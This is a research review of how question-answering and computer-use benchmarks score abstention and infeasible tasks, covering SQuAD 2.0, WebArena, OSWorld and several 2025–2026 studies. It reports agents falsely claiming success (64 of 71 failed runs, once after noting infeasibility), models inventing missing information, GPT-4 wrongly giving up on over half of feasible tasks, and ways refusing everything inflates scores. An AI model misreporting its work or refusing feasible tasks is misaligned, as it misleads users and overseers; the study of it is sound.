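Label errors make the highest scores harder to interpret. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable development questions and found that 7% had an answer in the paragraph. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, found 10.9% in a sample of 230. If 7% of all the unanswerable development questions are mislabeled, then on about 420 questions a model gets full marks for wrongly giving up and none for the right answer, and a model that read perfectly would lose about 3.5 points.

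### Surface cues

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by using features that happen to accompany them. How easy this is depends heavily on how the questions were made. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the crowdsourced questions in their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, with two kinds generated automatically. One pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other swaps a name, number or adjective in an answerable question. They trained and tested the same models on each kind in turn. The best score was 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, 83.0 on questions with swapped paragraphs and 89.6 on questions with swapped words.

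The planted wrong answers also worked as intended. When the 2018 models answered an unanswerable question, their answer exactly matched the planted phrase 49% to 55% of the time, as expected if the models pick the most related phrase. But people who answered such questions matched it 46% of the time, so some of the phrases were tempting to humans as well.

The crowdworkers' wording also hinted at which questions were unanswerable. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) reports how often training questions containing negations were unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with 37% and 34% in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 could therefore learn to abstain whenever it sees a negation.

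To test whether models had learned to treat negation as a sign that a question has no answer, Sen and Saffari negated every test question, for example turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never gave the original answer to the negated question, while one trained on Natural Questions usually did. They attribute the difference to bias in the training questions. That is plausible, but a model that understood negation would also have stopped giving the original answer. A better test would use negated questions that do have an answer in the text.

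With the question deleted entirely, the SQuAD 2.0 model still scored 49.5, probably because it abstained almost every time rather than because it barely needs the question. Always abstaining would earn 50.1 on the same set. With only the first word of the question, the model's score fell to 22.8.

Asai and Choi trained a model to predict whether SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable, using only their wording. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that could also read the paragraph was right 94% of the time. The wording therefore contains some cues, but most of the improvement over guessing comes from comparing the question with the paragraph.

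That comparison may still be shallow. Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions in a sample of SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs by type. About 21% were jumbles of names, either taken from the text or invented, and another 21% had a premise that the text contradicts. Only 16% asked for something the text could plausibly have contained but didn't. In QuAC, where the person asking cannot see the text, 71% of unanswerable questions were of this last type. A model can catch many jumbles and contradictions by noticing a mismatch with the paragraph, but to reject a sensible question it has to establish that nothing in the text answers it.

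### Declining on other data

A model that has learned to recognize when a text lacks an answer should be able to do so on new material, but early results were poor. Yatskar trained a model related to BiDAF on SQuAD 2.0, and it scored 34.3 on QuAC, compared with 60.6 for a model trained on QuAC. The QuAC model scored 25.4 on SQuAD 2.0, about half the score from always abstaining. These scores combine answering and abstaining, so they don't show which of the two failed.

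Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, wrote very simple questions about single sentences, such as when or where an event happened. Some could be answered from the sentence and others could not. For the easy unanswerable questions, the sentence contained nothing of the right type, as with a "when" question about "He was arrested for his crimes". For the harder ones, it contained a time or place that was not the answer. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 78% of that dataset's own unanswerable questions, but on 28% of the easy new ones and 21% of the harder ones.

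The result on the easy group is surprising, because a model that only checked for a date would have got the "when" questions right. The design of SQuAD 2.0 may partly explain it. Every unanswerable question in the dataset comes with a plausible answer in the text, so the model had little practice with texts that contain no candidate answer.

Sulem and colleagues got much better results by first training the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Abstention rose to 76% on the easy group and 46% on the harder group. The score on answerable questions also rose, from 62 to 72, so the model had not simply become more willing to decline. When they merged the "neither" label with "follows", abstention reached only 47% and 26%. Examples in which the text leaves a matter open therefore seem to have been an important part of the training.

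Abdumalikov and colleagues showed that a model trained on easy negatives can fail badly on harder ones. They trained T5 on Natural Questions together with questions paired with random passages, for which the right response was "unanswerable". T5 learned to abstain when the passage was about something else. It abstained on 98% of new random pairings, but on only 1.1% of passages that discussed the question without answering it. One such passage, paired with a question about which actor plays King Joffrey, praised the performance without naming the actor.

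Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training set raised abstention on these related passages to 99.9%. This test differs from that of Sulem and colleagues, who seemed to find the opposite. Abdumalikov and colleagues used only unanswerable passages, all from ChatGPT, and did not report a rate of false give-ups, so a model that declined every question about a ChatGPT passage would have done just as well. Sulem and colleagues included answerable questions, which rules out declining every question as an explanation for their gains.

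### Questions that people really ask

Unanswerable questions also arise by accident. For NewsQA, a dataset of news articles, one group of crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing only a headline and summary, and another group looked for the answers in the full article. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article, and that the dataset's creators left them out of the final version. Some of these had the wrong label, and others asked for things outside the task, such as a summary.

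The share of unanswerable questions is much higher when people ask without a particular text in mind. It is 50% in the training set of Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA, for which native speakers of 11 languages wrote questions they wanted answered. Asai and Choi grouped 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions by why they had no answer, and measured how often a strong model failed to recognize the questions in each group as unanswerable.

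| Reason | Share of the 450 | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unclear or has no single answer | 38% | 7% |
| The article lacks a simple fact | 25% | 24% |
| The answer is too long or complex for one paragraph | 20% | 23% |
| The answer combines facts from several places | 6% | 19% |
| The annotator overlooked the answer | 8% | 49% |
| The question has a false premise | 3% | 14% |

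The largest group, unclear questions, was also the easiest for the model, which could often recognize them without reading the article. It did worse when the question was sensible but the article only looked relevant. Asked "who sang the song angel of my life" and given an article about Billy Joel's "My Life", a different song, the model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. Even after training on unanswerable questions, it still picked the phrase most related to the question.

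The model had a 49% error rate on questions that annotators had mistakenly labeled unanswerable, partly because it sometimes found the answer they had missed and was marked wrong. Training on such labels teaches the model to give up on answerable questions.

About half of the questions were unanswerable only because of the article they were paired with or the required answer format. When Asai and Choi searched for the simple facts missing from the articles, they found about three quarters of them on websites other than Wikipedia and most of the rest in other Wikipedia articles. An agent with a search engine could answer these questions, so the "unanswerable" label, which was right for a model given one article, would be wrong for that agent.

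In specialist documents, models can decline answerable questions more often than they answer unanswerable ones. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers what they would want to know about a mobile app's use of their data, without showing them its privacy policy. Legal experts then looked for the answers in the policy. In 124 of 137 analyzed mistakes about answerability, a BERT model treated an answerable question as unanswerable. Of these 124 questions, 19 were debatable because at least one expert had found no answer.

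Of the unanswerable questions the experts could understand, half were about things they would expect a privacy policy to cover, and 17%, such as whether an app takes up much space, had nothing to do with privacy policies. A user may find it useful to know that a policy doesn't mention selling data, but a question about storage space is one for another source.

### Abstention benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

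Current models are much better than those of 2018 at finding answers, but they still often fail to abstain. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They tested 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and used another language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. When the models did abstain, they were usually right to, so their main error was the false continue, answering when they should have abstained.

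Two models trained to reason step by step abstained on average 24% less than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science questions, where they were better at finding answers. They often invented the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the stages of training of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered abstention, as one would expect when the reward gives no credit for declining to answer.

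An earlier training stage, in which the model imitates example responses, had already made it abstain much less often on questions whose context lacks a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few such questions. If so, the drop came from training on almost none of them, but they did not test this by varying their share of the examples.

Some reasoning models seem to notice that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

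Newer models do not reliably abstain either. *TrustDABench* (2026) tests models on questions about tables, including some that cannot be answered from the tables. The best model, GPT-5.5, failed to refuse about two thirds of the unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to refuse 80% and 84% on the two datasets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to refuse 88% and 94%.

Telling recognition from a general readiness to decline takes paired questions, which SQuAD 2.0 and several later benchmarks lack, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, built such pairs. They used language models to write 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question appears once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions include the option to abstain, which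 is correct only in the second. Five of the eight models they tested show the range of results:

| Model | Abstains when the right answer is present | Abstains when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Most of the gap between Astra and Terra in the right-hand column is already there when the answer is present, so that column alone exaggerates how much better Astra is at recognizing missing answers.

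Abstaining on both versions can still be sensible. A model that doesn't know an obscure fact about the Arctic cannot tell whether the right answer is on the list. It then declines because the question is hard for it, without having recognized that the right answer is missing.

The published rates also suggest that when the right answer was missing, Astra probably picked a wrong option on most of the questions it could otherwise have answered. With the right answer present, it answered 37% of the questions and got about nine in ten of those right. With the right answer missing, it still chose a wrong option on 26% of the questions. The wrong options may partly explain this, because many were slightly altered versions of the truth, such as a different number. No expert checked the questions, so some labels may also be wrong.

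Tests of models' confidence in their answers show the same difficulty. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) divides questions into those that a model answers correctly, those that it gets wrong although they have an answer, and those that have no answer. Models were more confident when they answered correctly, but their confidence barely distinguished the other two groups. This held for five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and also for real users' questions that contained false premises. If a developer makes such a model abstain below a confidence threshold, it will therefore decline hard questions along with unanswerable ones.

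## Infeasible tasks in web and desktop benchmarks

Researchers building benchmarks for web and desktop agents borrowed the idea of unanswerable questions from reading comprehension tests, but used it much less. About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, whereas fewer than one task in ten is infeasible in WebArena and OSWorld. With so few infeasible tasks, an agent that never declines loses few points. An early experiment on WebArena shows the effect on scores.

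### WebArena's "N/A" tasks

Some of WebArena's 812 tasks can't be completed because information, a permission or a function is missing. Zhou and colleagues call these tasks unachievable and name SQuAD 2.0 as the inspiration for them. One such task asks for the contact number of the benchmark's shop, which the site doesn't give. The reference answer is "N/A", and an agent earns the point for any equivalent reply.

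The published success rates on unachievable tasks, such as 77.78% and 8.33%, are consistent with 36 such tasks (28/36 and 3/36), or 4.4% of the benchmark. Five computer science students tried a sample of 170 tasks and got every unachievable one right, along with 77.3% of the others. The percentages imply that the sample included only seven unachievable tasks, so the students' perfect record is weak evidence about people in general.

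### The prompt experiment of 2023

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a prompt that described the browser, the allowed actions and a set of rules. They tested it with and without an instruction to stop if the agent believed the task was impossible. The counts below reproduce the published percentages for the agents that reasoned step by step before each action.

| Model and prompt | Achievable tasks solved (of 776) | Unachievable tasks solved (of 36) | All tasks (of 812) |
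|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the hint | 67 (8.63%) | 28 (77.78%) | 95 (11.70%) |
| GPT-4 without it | 101 (13.02%) | 16 (44.44%) | 117 (14.41%) |
| GPT-3.5 with the hint | 50 (6.44%) | 21 (58.33%) | 71 (8.75%) |
| GPT-3.5 without it | 47 (6.06%) | 3 (8.33%) | 50 (6.16%) |

Without the hint, GPT-4 got 34 more achievable tasks right and 12 fewer unachievable ones, a net gain of 22. The hint had made it far too quick to give up. With the hint, it wrongly called 54.9% of the achievable tasks (about 426) impossible and correctly declined 28 unachievable ones, so only 6% of its roughly 454 declines were correct.

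An agent that declined 54.9% of tasks regardless of feasibility would have got about 20 of the 36 unachievable ones right. GPT-4 got 28 right, and chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore probably responding to something about these tasks, but a general tendency to decline could account for most of the ones it got right.

The tasks GPT-4 wrongly declined were also harder for it than the rest. With the hint, it solved 67 of the roughly 350 feasible tasks it didn't declare impossible, or 19%. Removing the hint added only 34 successes, or 8% of the 426 tasks it had given up on. This comparison is rough because it assumes GPT-4 would have solved the same 67 tasks without the hint, but it is consistent with GPT-4 giving up more often on harder tasks.

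Whether the hint pays depends on the share of infeasible tasks. It raised GPT-4's success by 33.3 percentage points on unachievable tasks and lowered it by 4.4 points on achievable ones. If *u* is the share of infeasible tasks, the hint raises the total score only when

33.3*u* > 4.4(1 − *u*),

that is, when *u* is above about 12%. This is the threshold rule from the earlier derivation applied to a prompt instead of a single decision. WebArena's 4.4% is well below the break-even point, so a developer who tunes a prompt to the total score would drop the hint. The resulting agent would invent an answer, or otherwise carry on, on more of the infeasible tasks.

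The hint raised GPT-3.5's total by 21 tasks, 18 of them unachievable, and didn't reduce the number of achievable tasks it got right. Without the hint, GPT-3.5 seldom recognized that a task was impossible and tended instead to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps. Removing that one instruction from the prompt widened GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 24 tasks to 67.

Those models and their success rates are long out of date. Later WebArena results seldom show how newer agents do on the 36 unachievable tasks, because a single overall success rate combines them with the other tasks. For example, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports an overall rate and a rate for each site, neither of which separates achievable from unachievable tasks. Evidence about newer agents comes mainly from OSWorld.

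### OSWorld's FAIL action

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, and Xie and colleagues made 30 of them (8.1%) infeasible. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, these tasks typically ask for something that an application doesn't support. An agent earns 1 point for choosing FAIL on such a task. On the other tasks, a program inspects the final state of the machine and awards up to 1 point.

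In 2024, an agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would have scored 8.1%. The language-model agents in the original paper scored between 0.99% and 12.24%, so even the best scored only about 50% higher than that. Scores have since risen enough that refusing every task is no longer competitive. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) lists a leaderboard score of 86.0 for Claude Fable 5, against 72.4 for the human testers.

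At that level, the infeasible tasks matter instead because they are worth about 8 points, while an agent scoring 86 loses 14 in total. An agent that never declines a task can't score above about 92, however well it operates a computer.

A recent agent by Kumar and colleagues, built on Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus, divides its work into three stages. First, a gate checks whether the task is feasible. It may run harmless commands, look at the open windows, read files and search the web, but it may not change anything. If the task passes, a planner writes a list of milestones, and an executor then operates the mouse and keyboard for up to 100 steps.

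The system ran on 361 tasks, of which 27 were infeasible. The gate refused 20 of the 27 (74%) and none of the 334 feasible tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 caught 78% of WebArena's unachievable tasks, but it also gave up on more than half of the feasible ones. The two benchmarks differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress. Still, the gate was probably not just refusing tasks that looked hard, because it would then also have refused some of the feasible tasks that the system later failed.

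The executor, by contrast, never used its action for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls to the model. The system therefore could not earn credit on the seven infeasible tasks that got past the gate. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success. In one of these, the executor wrote in its reasoning that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done.

The same model was good at declining infeasible tasks when its job was to check feasibility, but never declined any when its job was to finish the task. A plausible reason is that the feasibility gate gathers evidence about the machine before any attempt, while the executor starts from a plan that assumes the task is possible. The gate's refusals added 20 tasks, or 5.5 percentage points, to the system's score.

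The OSWorld tasks are public and the gate could search the web, so its clean record could in principle come from finding the benchmark's own files. Epoch AI noted that agents could cheat on OSWorld in this way, but knew of no case in which one had.

### How the infeasible set moves

A small change of wording can make a task feasible or infeasible, so a benchmark's set of infeasible tasks can change when its developers edit it. In the drawing program from the opening section, a request to export a DXF file is infeasible. If the developers change it to "export the drawing in a format that I can put on a web page", the agent can satisfy it with an SVG file. An edit can also make a feasible task infeasible by adding a detail that the program can't provide, such as a particular file format or resolution.

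OSWorld's developers have changed its wording often. Epoch AI reports that their July 2025 update, OSWorld-Verified, altered most of the task instructions and scoring programs, and that they had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Epoch AI warns that fixing tasks that were needlessly hard or impossible makes agents appear to improve even if they don't. It says about 8% of tasks are impossible by design, but doesn't count how many tasks the revisions moved into or out of that group.

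Published counts of OSWorld's infeasible tasks differ. The original paper has 30 among 369 tasks, and Kumar and colleagues have 27 among 361. Researchers usually leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, which explains the smaller total but probably not the three missing infeasible tasks. Kumar and colleagues also used a clarified wording for 13 tasks. OSWorld scores from different papers, even in the same year, may therefore refer to slightly different sets of infeasible tasks.

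In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite OSWorld's instructions so that each one mentioned whatever the scoring program checked, such as an exact file name. The share of successful attempts rose from 57.6% to 68.1% for an agent based on GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 50.8% to 55.5% for Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. GPT-5's gain of 10.5 points is larger than the share of OSWorld tasks that are infeasible.

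Some of the rewrites instead introduced constraints that no agent could satisfy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore compared runs before and after each change, used "impossible task" as one of the labels for harmful rewrites, and corrected some instructions by hand. Rewriting is also a problem for tasks that are infeasible on purpose, because their scoring programs check only whether the agent declined. An instruction that spelled out this criterion would give the answer away.

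Tasks can also become infeasible without anyone editing them. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, according to Epoch AI, and may become infeasible when the sites change. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend, and the scoring program looks for particular elements at fixed positions in a travel site's pages. If the site's owners redesign those pages, the agent can still do what the user asked, but the scoring program can no longer give it credit.

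*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task about the battery percentage that was impossible because the folder where Linux keeps power supply information was empty. The paper classes the task as broken, so an agent that correctly chose FAIL would presumably have earned no credit.

*Web$hell* (2026) describes an evaluation on WebArena-Verified, a revised release of WebArena with checked answers. The evaluation left out 23 of the 812 tasks because a required copy of Wikipedia could no longer be downloaded. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues made 36 WebArena tasks unachievable on purpose. If the 23 tasks had stayed in, an agent that correctly reported the information as unavailable would have been marked wrong.

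Label errors have a similar effect. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports correcting 71 WebArena tasks with faulty labels, which ranged from small typing errors to contradictions that changed the result. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that a review of 229 WebArena tasks found annotation errors in 75 and scoring problems in another 59. In a category of 36 tasks, each wrong label moves an agent's success rate by 2.8 percentage points, so a few errors could hide a real difference between two agents.

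### New tools and old labels

Extra tools can make an infeasible request feasible, as the SVG converter did for the DXF request. Agents on OSWorld can use tools outside the application a task is about. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and that in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. It observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages to build a spreadsheet from a set of documents.

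OSWorld accepts any route to the right final state on a feasible task, but only FAIL on an infeasible one. If a user asks for an effect that the image editor lacks and the agent produces it with a script, the agent scores zero even though the user may be satisfied. Whether the script properly completes the task depends on whether the user wanted the effect or wanted it done in that editor, and the instruction often doesn't specify which.

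The same question arises for OSMCP, a benchmark that Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built from OSWorld in *AnyAct*. They selected 198 tasks from seven applications, 21 of them infeasible, and kept the original instructions and scoring programs. They also gave agents 122 new tools that operate the applications directly, for example by writing to spreadsheet cells without clicking. Some of these tools might make a formerly infeasible task possible, but the original scoring program would still accept only FAIL.

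Xu and colleagues chose a subset of seven applications, which also raised the share of infeasible tasks from 8.1% in the original benchmark to 10.6% in OSMCP. An agent that refuses every task therefore scores 2.5 points higher on OSMCP.

### OSWorld 2.0 removes the category

The same research group released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026 with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The new version appears to no longer include deliberately infeasible tasks. Two people independently carried out each task from start to finish and checked that an agent could solve it from the instruction and the environment, and then several strong agents tried it. The developers revised tasks that caused disagreement and removed those that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

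Some tasks still contain incomplete evidence or conflicting records that nothing on the computer can resolve. For these, the developers supply a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts about the task. In one task, the agent must submit a travel expense claim and should ask the user before submitting if the receipts don't add up. As in HiL-Bench, such a task is feasible only because the agent can ask.

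Only six of the 108 tasks test this ability. On those six, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. The paper lists guessing instead of asking the user as a common failure. With so few tasks, the difference between the two models may well be due to chance.

Scoring now also gives partial credit. A program checks the final state of each task against about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent earns credit for those it meets. This suits long tasks, since the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of them but earned 54.8% of the partial credit. On infeasible tasks, however, partial credit would again reward agents for continuing instead of giving up.

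OSWorld 2.0 can still reveal false give-ups, because declining any of its tasks is a mistake. It cannot show whether an agent would report a missing feature. It also doesn't penalize an agent for never declining, which is how the executor tended to behave in the system that Kumar and colleagues tested.

### What each scoring rule rewards

The table compares the benchmarks by their share of infeasible tasks, the signal for declining, and the score an agent would get by declining every task. For reference, it also includes SQuAD 2.0 and AgentAbstain, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues described earlier.

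| Benchmark | Share of infeasible tasks | How the agent declines | Scoring rule | Score for declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (test set) | 48.9% | Gives no answer | Full marks if the question is unanswerable, otherwise 0 | 48.9% |
| WebArena | 4.4% (36 of 812) | Replies "N/A" or an equivalent | 1 if the task is unachievable, otherwise 0 | 4.4% |
| OSWorld | 8.1% (30 of 369) | Chooses FAIL | 1 if the task is infeasible, otherwise 0 | 8.1% |
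| OSMCP | 10.6% (21 of 198) | Chooses FAIL | Same as OSWorld | 10.6% |
| AgentAbstain | 50%, including tasks that are possible but harmful | Refuses explicitly or asks for clarification | Credit only if both tasks in a pair are right | 0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | None intended | No credit for declining; may ask a simulated user | Checkpoints on the final state | 0% of tasks completed |

In most of the benchmarks, an agent that declines every task gets a score equal to the share of infeasible tasks, so a score on WebArena or OSWorld means little unless it is well above that share. AgentAbstain avoids this problem by scoring tasks in pairs, and OSWorld 2.0 by having no tasks on which declining is right.

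A more sensible agent would try each task and choose FAIL only when it gets stuck. Suppose an agent solves 203 of OSWorld's 339 feasible tasks, or 60%, and always notices when it has failed. If it never declines, it scores 55.0%. If it chooses FAIL whenever it is stuck, it also gets credit for all 30 infeasible tasks and scores 63.1%, without ever distinguishing an infeasible task from a hard one. It loses no points on the 136 feasible tasks that it wrongly calls impossible, because it had already failed them.

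An agent that declares every task infeasible would score 100% on the infeasible tasks alone. But it would also tell a user who asked for a feasible edit that the program couldn't do it, and the user might stop looking for a way.

One remedy is to report success on feasible tasks only, which removes the reward for refusing. On that measure, GPT-4 scored 8.63% on WebArena with the hint and 13.02% without it. But this measure also does not penalize false continues, so an agent that invents a telephone number for the shop scores the same as one that reports that none exists. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing success rates for both feasible and infeasible tasks.

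A combined score may not show whether an agent got better at completing feasible tasks or at recognizing infeasible ones. On OSMCP, the agent that Xu and colleagues built solved 153 of 198 tasks, or 77.3%. If it handled all 21 infeasible tasks correctly, it solved 74.6% of the feasible ones, and if it handled none correctly, it solved 86.4%. The next best system scored 143.33 points, fewer than ten points behind. The infeasible tasks are worth 21 points, so the gap could come entirely from how often each system chose FAIL.

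### Checking the reason

Even separate rates show only that the agent declined, since a bare "N/A" or FAIL doesn't include the reason. For example, three agents might reply "N/A" when asked for the shop's contact number. One read the contact page and found no number, another couldn't find the contact page, and the third gave up after a page failed to load. WebArena's rule gives all three the point, although only the first had good grounds for its answer. The other two would also have replied "N/A" if the page had listed a number.

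Zhou and colleagues saw GPT-4 explain why tasks were unachievable, even without the hint. However, the task score depends on the reply, not on those explanations. OSWorld's FAIL action gives a developer even less information because it contains no text.

A benchmark could require the agent to choose a reason from a list, such as WebArena's three causes. If the 36 tasks were evenly divided among them, an agent that declined everything and always named the same cause would earn 12 points instead of 36. Requiring a reason also makes more work for the benchmark's developers, who must label each task with its cause and decide what to do when two causes apply. For example, a missing contact number is missing information, but an agent might reasonably describe it as a missing contact function.

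Benchmarks can also check the agent's actions. According to *Web$hell*, the scoring program for WebArena-Verified examines both the final response and the recorded interactions with the site. A benchmark could use such a record to credit "N/A" only if the agent had opened the pages where the information would have been. This would help distinguish agents that searched from those that simply gave up, but it would also penalize an agent that reached the right conclusion by an unexpected route.

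*MIRAGE-Bench* uses a language model as the judge. For each situation, such as a request about a product or code repository that doesn't exist, the judge reads the agent's reasoning and action and gives a score from 0 to 2 with a short explanation. It can therefore distinguish an agent that noticed the missing product from one that stopped for another reason. But the judge can make mistakes, and Dong and colleagues point out that every judge added to a benchmark also needs to be validated.

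A written reason can also be a plausible guess. An agent might decline both the SVG and the DXF request by saying that the drawing program doesn't support the format. This would be true only for DXF, and a judge who read only the DXF run would give the explanation full marks.

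## Tests of whether agents recognize infeasibility or only difficulty

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test agents on feasible and infeasible versions of the same task, or check the reason an agent gives for stopping. These tests offer better evidence of whether agents recognize infeasibility than a bare "N/A" on WebArena or FAIL on OSWorld. Most of the agents declined too seldom, so there is plenty of evidence that agents continue with infeasible tasks, but much less about whether they give up on feasible tasks merely because they are hard.

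### What would tell recognition from difficulty

An agent that recognizes infeasibility attempts the feasible task in a pair and declines the infeasible one. Paired tasks are a weak test of this when the feasible task is easy, because an agent that only counts failures can also do well. Suppose an agent declines any task after ten failed tries. It will decline every infeasible task. If each try at a feasible task has a 30% chance of success, the agent will solve 97% of the feasible tasks within ten tries and so handle 97% of the pairs correctly. If each try has only a 5% chance, it will handle 40% of the pairs correctly.

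A stricter test ranks the feasible tasks by solve rate and measures how often the agent declines at each level. An agent that reacts to difficulty will decline more often as the solve rate falls, and will decline tasks with a 2% solve rate almost as often as infeasible ones. An agent that recognizes infeasibility will decline infeasible tasks far more often than the hardest feasible ones. Even an ideal agent will wrongly give up somewhat more often on harder tasks, because hard and infeasible tasks look alike when failed tries are the only evidence. The jump in the decline rate between the hardest feasible tasks and the infeasible ones is therefore more informative than the rise across feasible tasks.

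A correct stated reason also helps show that the agent recognized infeasibility, if it names the decisive condition and the agent doesn't give the same reason on the feasible half of the tasks. Timing helps too, because an agent that declines after reading its list of tools, before trying anything, can't be reacting to its own failures. It may still be reacting to a request that only looks complicated.

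### Removing the tools that a task needs

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, by a team at the University of Edinburgh, presents FeasiGen, an automatic method for turning feasible tasks into infeasible ones. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempted 2,327 tasks from four public datasets in which the agent has a fixed list of tools. For each task, the team identified the tools used in every successful run. If every successful run on a payment task calls the payment tool, the task probably can't be done without it. Removing these shared tools produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

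Three models may all use the same tool when another would also work, so two annotators checked whether 283 sampled tasks could still be completed. They confirmed 268 (94.7%) as infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool was enough to complete the task. For example, the method had removed a dictionary but left a search engine and an encyclopedia. In two more, the user's request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks are feasible, and an agent that finds a way to complete one is wrongly scored as a false continue.

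The team then tested nine models. Before each task, they told the model to check whether its tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply only with "STOP" and what was missing. They also told it not to answer from memory or improvise with unrelated tools. The test measures whether a model can identify a missing tool when told to check for one, which is easier than discovering halfway through a task that a feature doesn't exist.

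Even so, false continues were common, with average rates across the four datasets ranging from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Runs that continued used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as runs that stopped early.

Larger models were not consistently better. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model had a higher false continue rate than the 70-billion-parameter model, and tended to offer partial answers or conditional suggestions instead of stopping. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest Qwen model, which tended to suggest outside services the user could try.

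The team checked 100 false continues by hand and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. The team suspects that the models had memorized answers from the public datasets, and it reports how many infeasible tasks each model "correctly completed". But those counts equal each model's total number of false continues, so they don't distinguish remembered answers from invented ones.

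### Whether the same models gave up on feasible tasks

An agent that always stopped would have a false continue rate of zero. The Edinburgh team also ran the nine models on the feasible originals, but it reported only their success rates, which count a false give-up and a failed attempt alike. The success rate still sets a limit, because a model cannot have declined a task that it solved. For GPT-5.5, the published figures imply the following:

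| Dataset | Feasible tasks solved | False give-ups, at most | Infeasible tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 83.3% | 16.7% | 76.2% |
| StableToolBench (many tools) | 55.9% | 44.1% | 87.0% |
| API-Bank (assorted services) | 45.9% | 54.1% | 78.3% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 19.4% | 80.6% | 64.5% |

On the first three datasets, GPT-5.5 declined infeasible tasks more often than it could have declined feasible ones, so it was responding at least partly to the missing tools. The same is true of all nine models on BFCL. On τ-bench, the upper limit on how often GPT-5.5 declined feasible tasks is too loose to support a conclusion, because it may have declined two thirds of those as well.

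The other models' results on τ-bench are evidence against the idea that agents decline whatever is hard. τ-bench was the hardest dataset, with success rates between 12% and 26%, so an agent that reacted to difficulty should have declined most often there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash declined 0.9% of the infeasible τ-bench tasks and Qwen3.5-9B declined 2.8%, and every Qwen and DeepSeek model continued on at least two thirds of these tasks. The team suggests that longer chains of tool calls make a missing tool harder to notice, which would mean that difficulty made these models less likely to decline.

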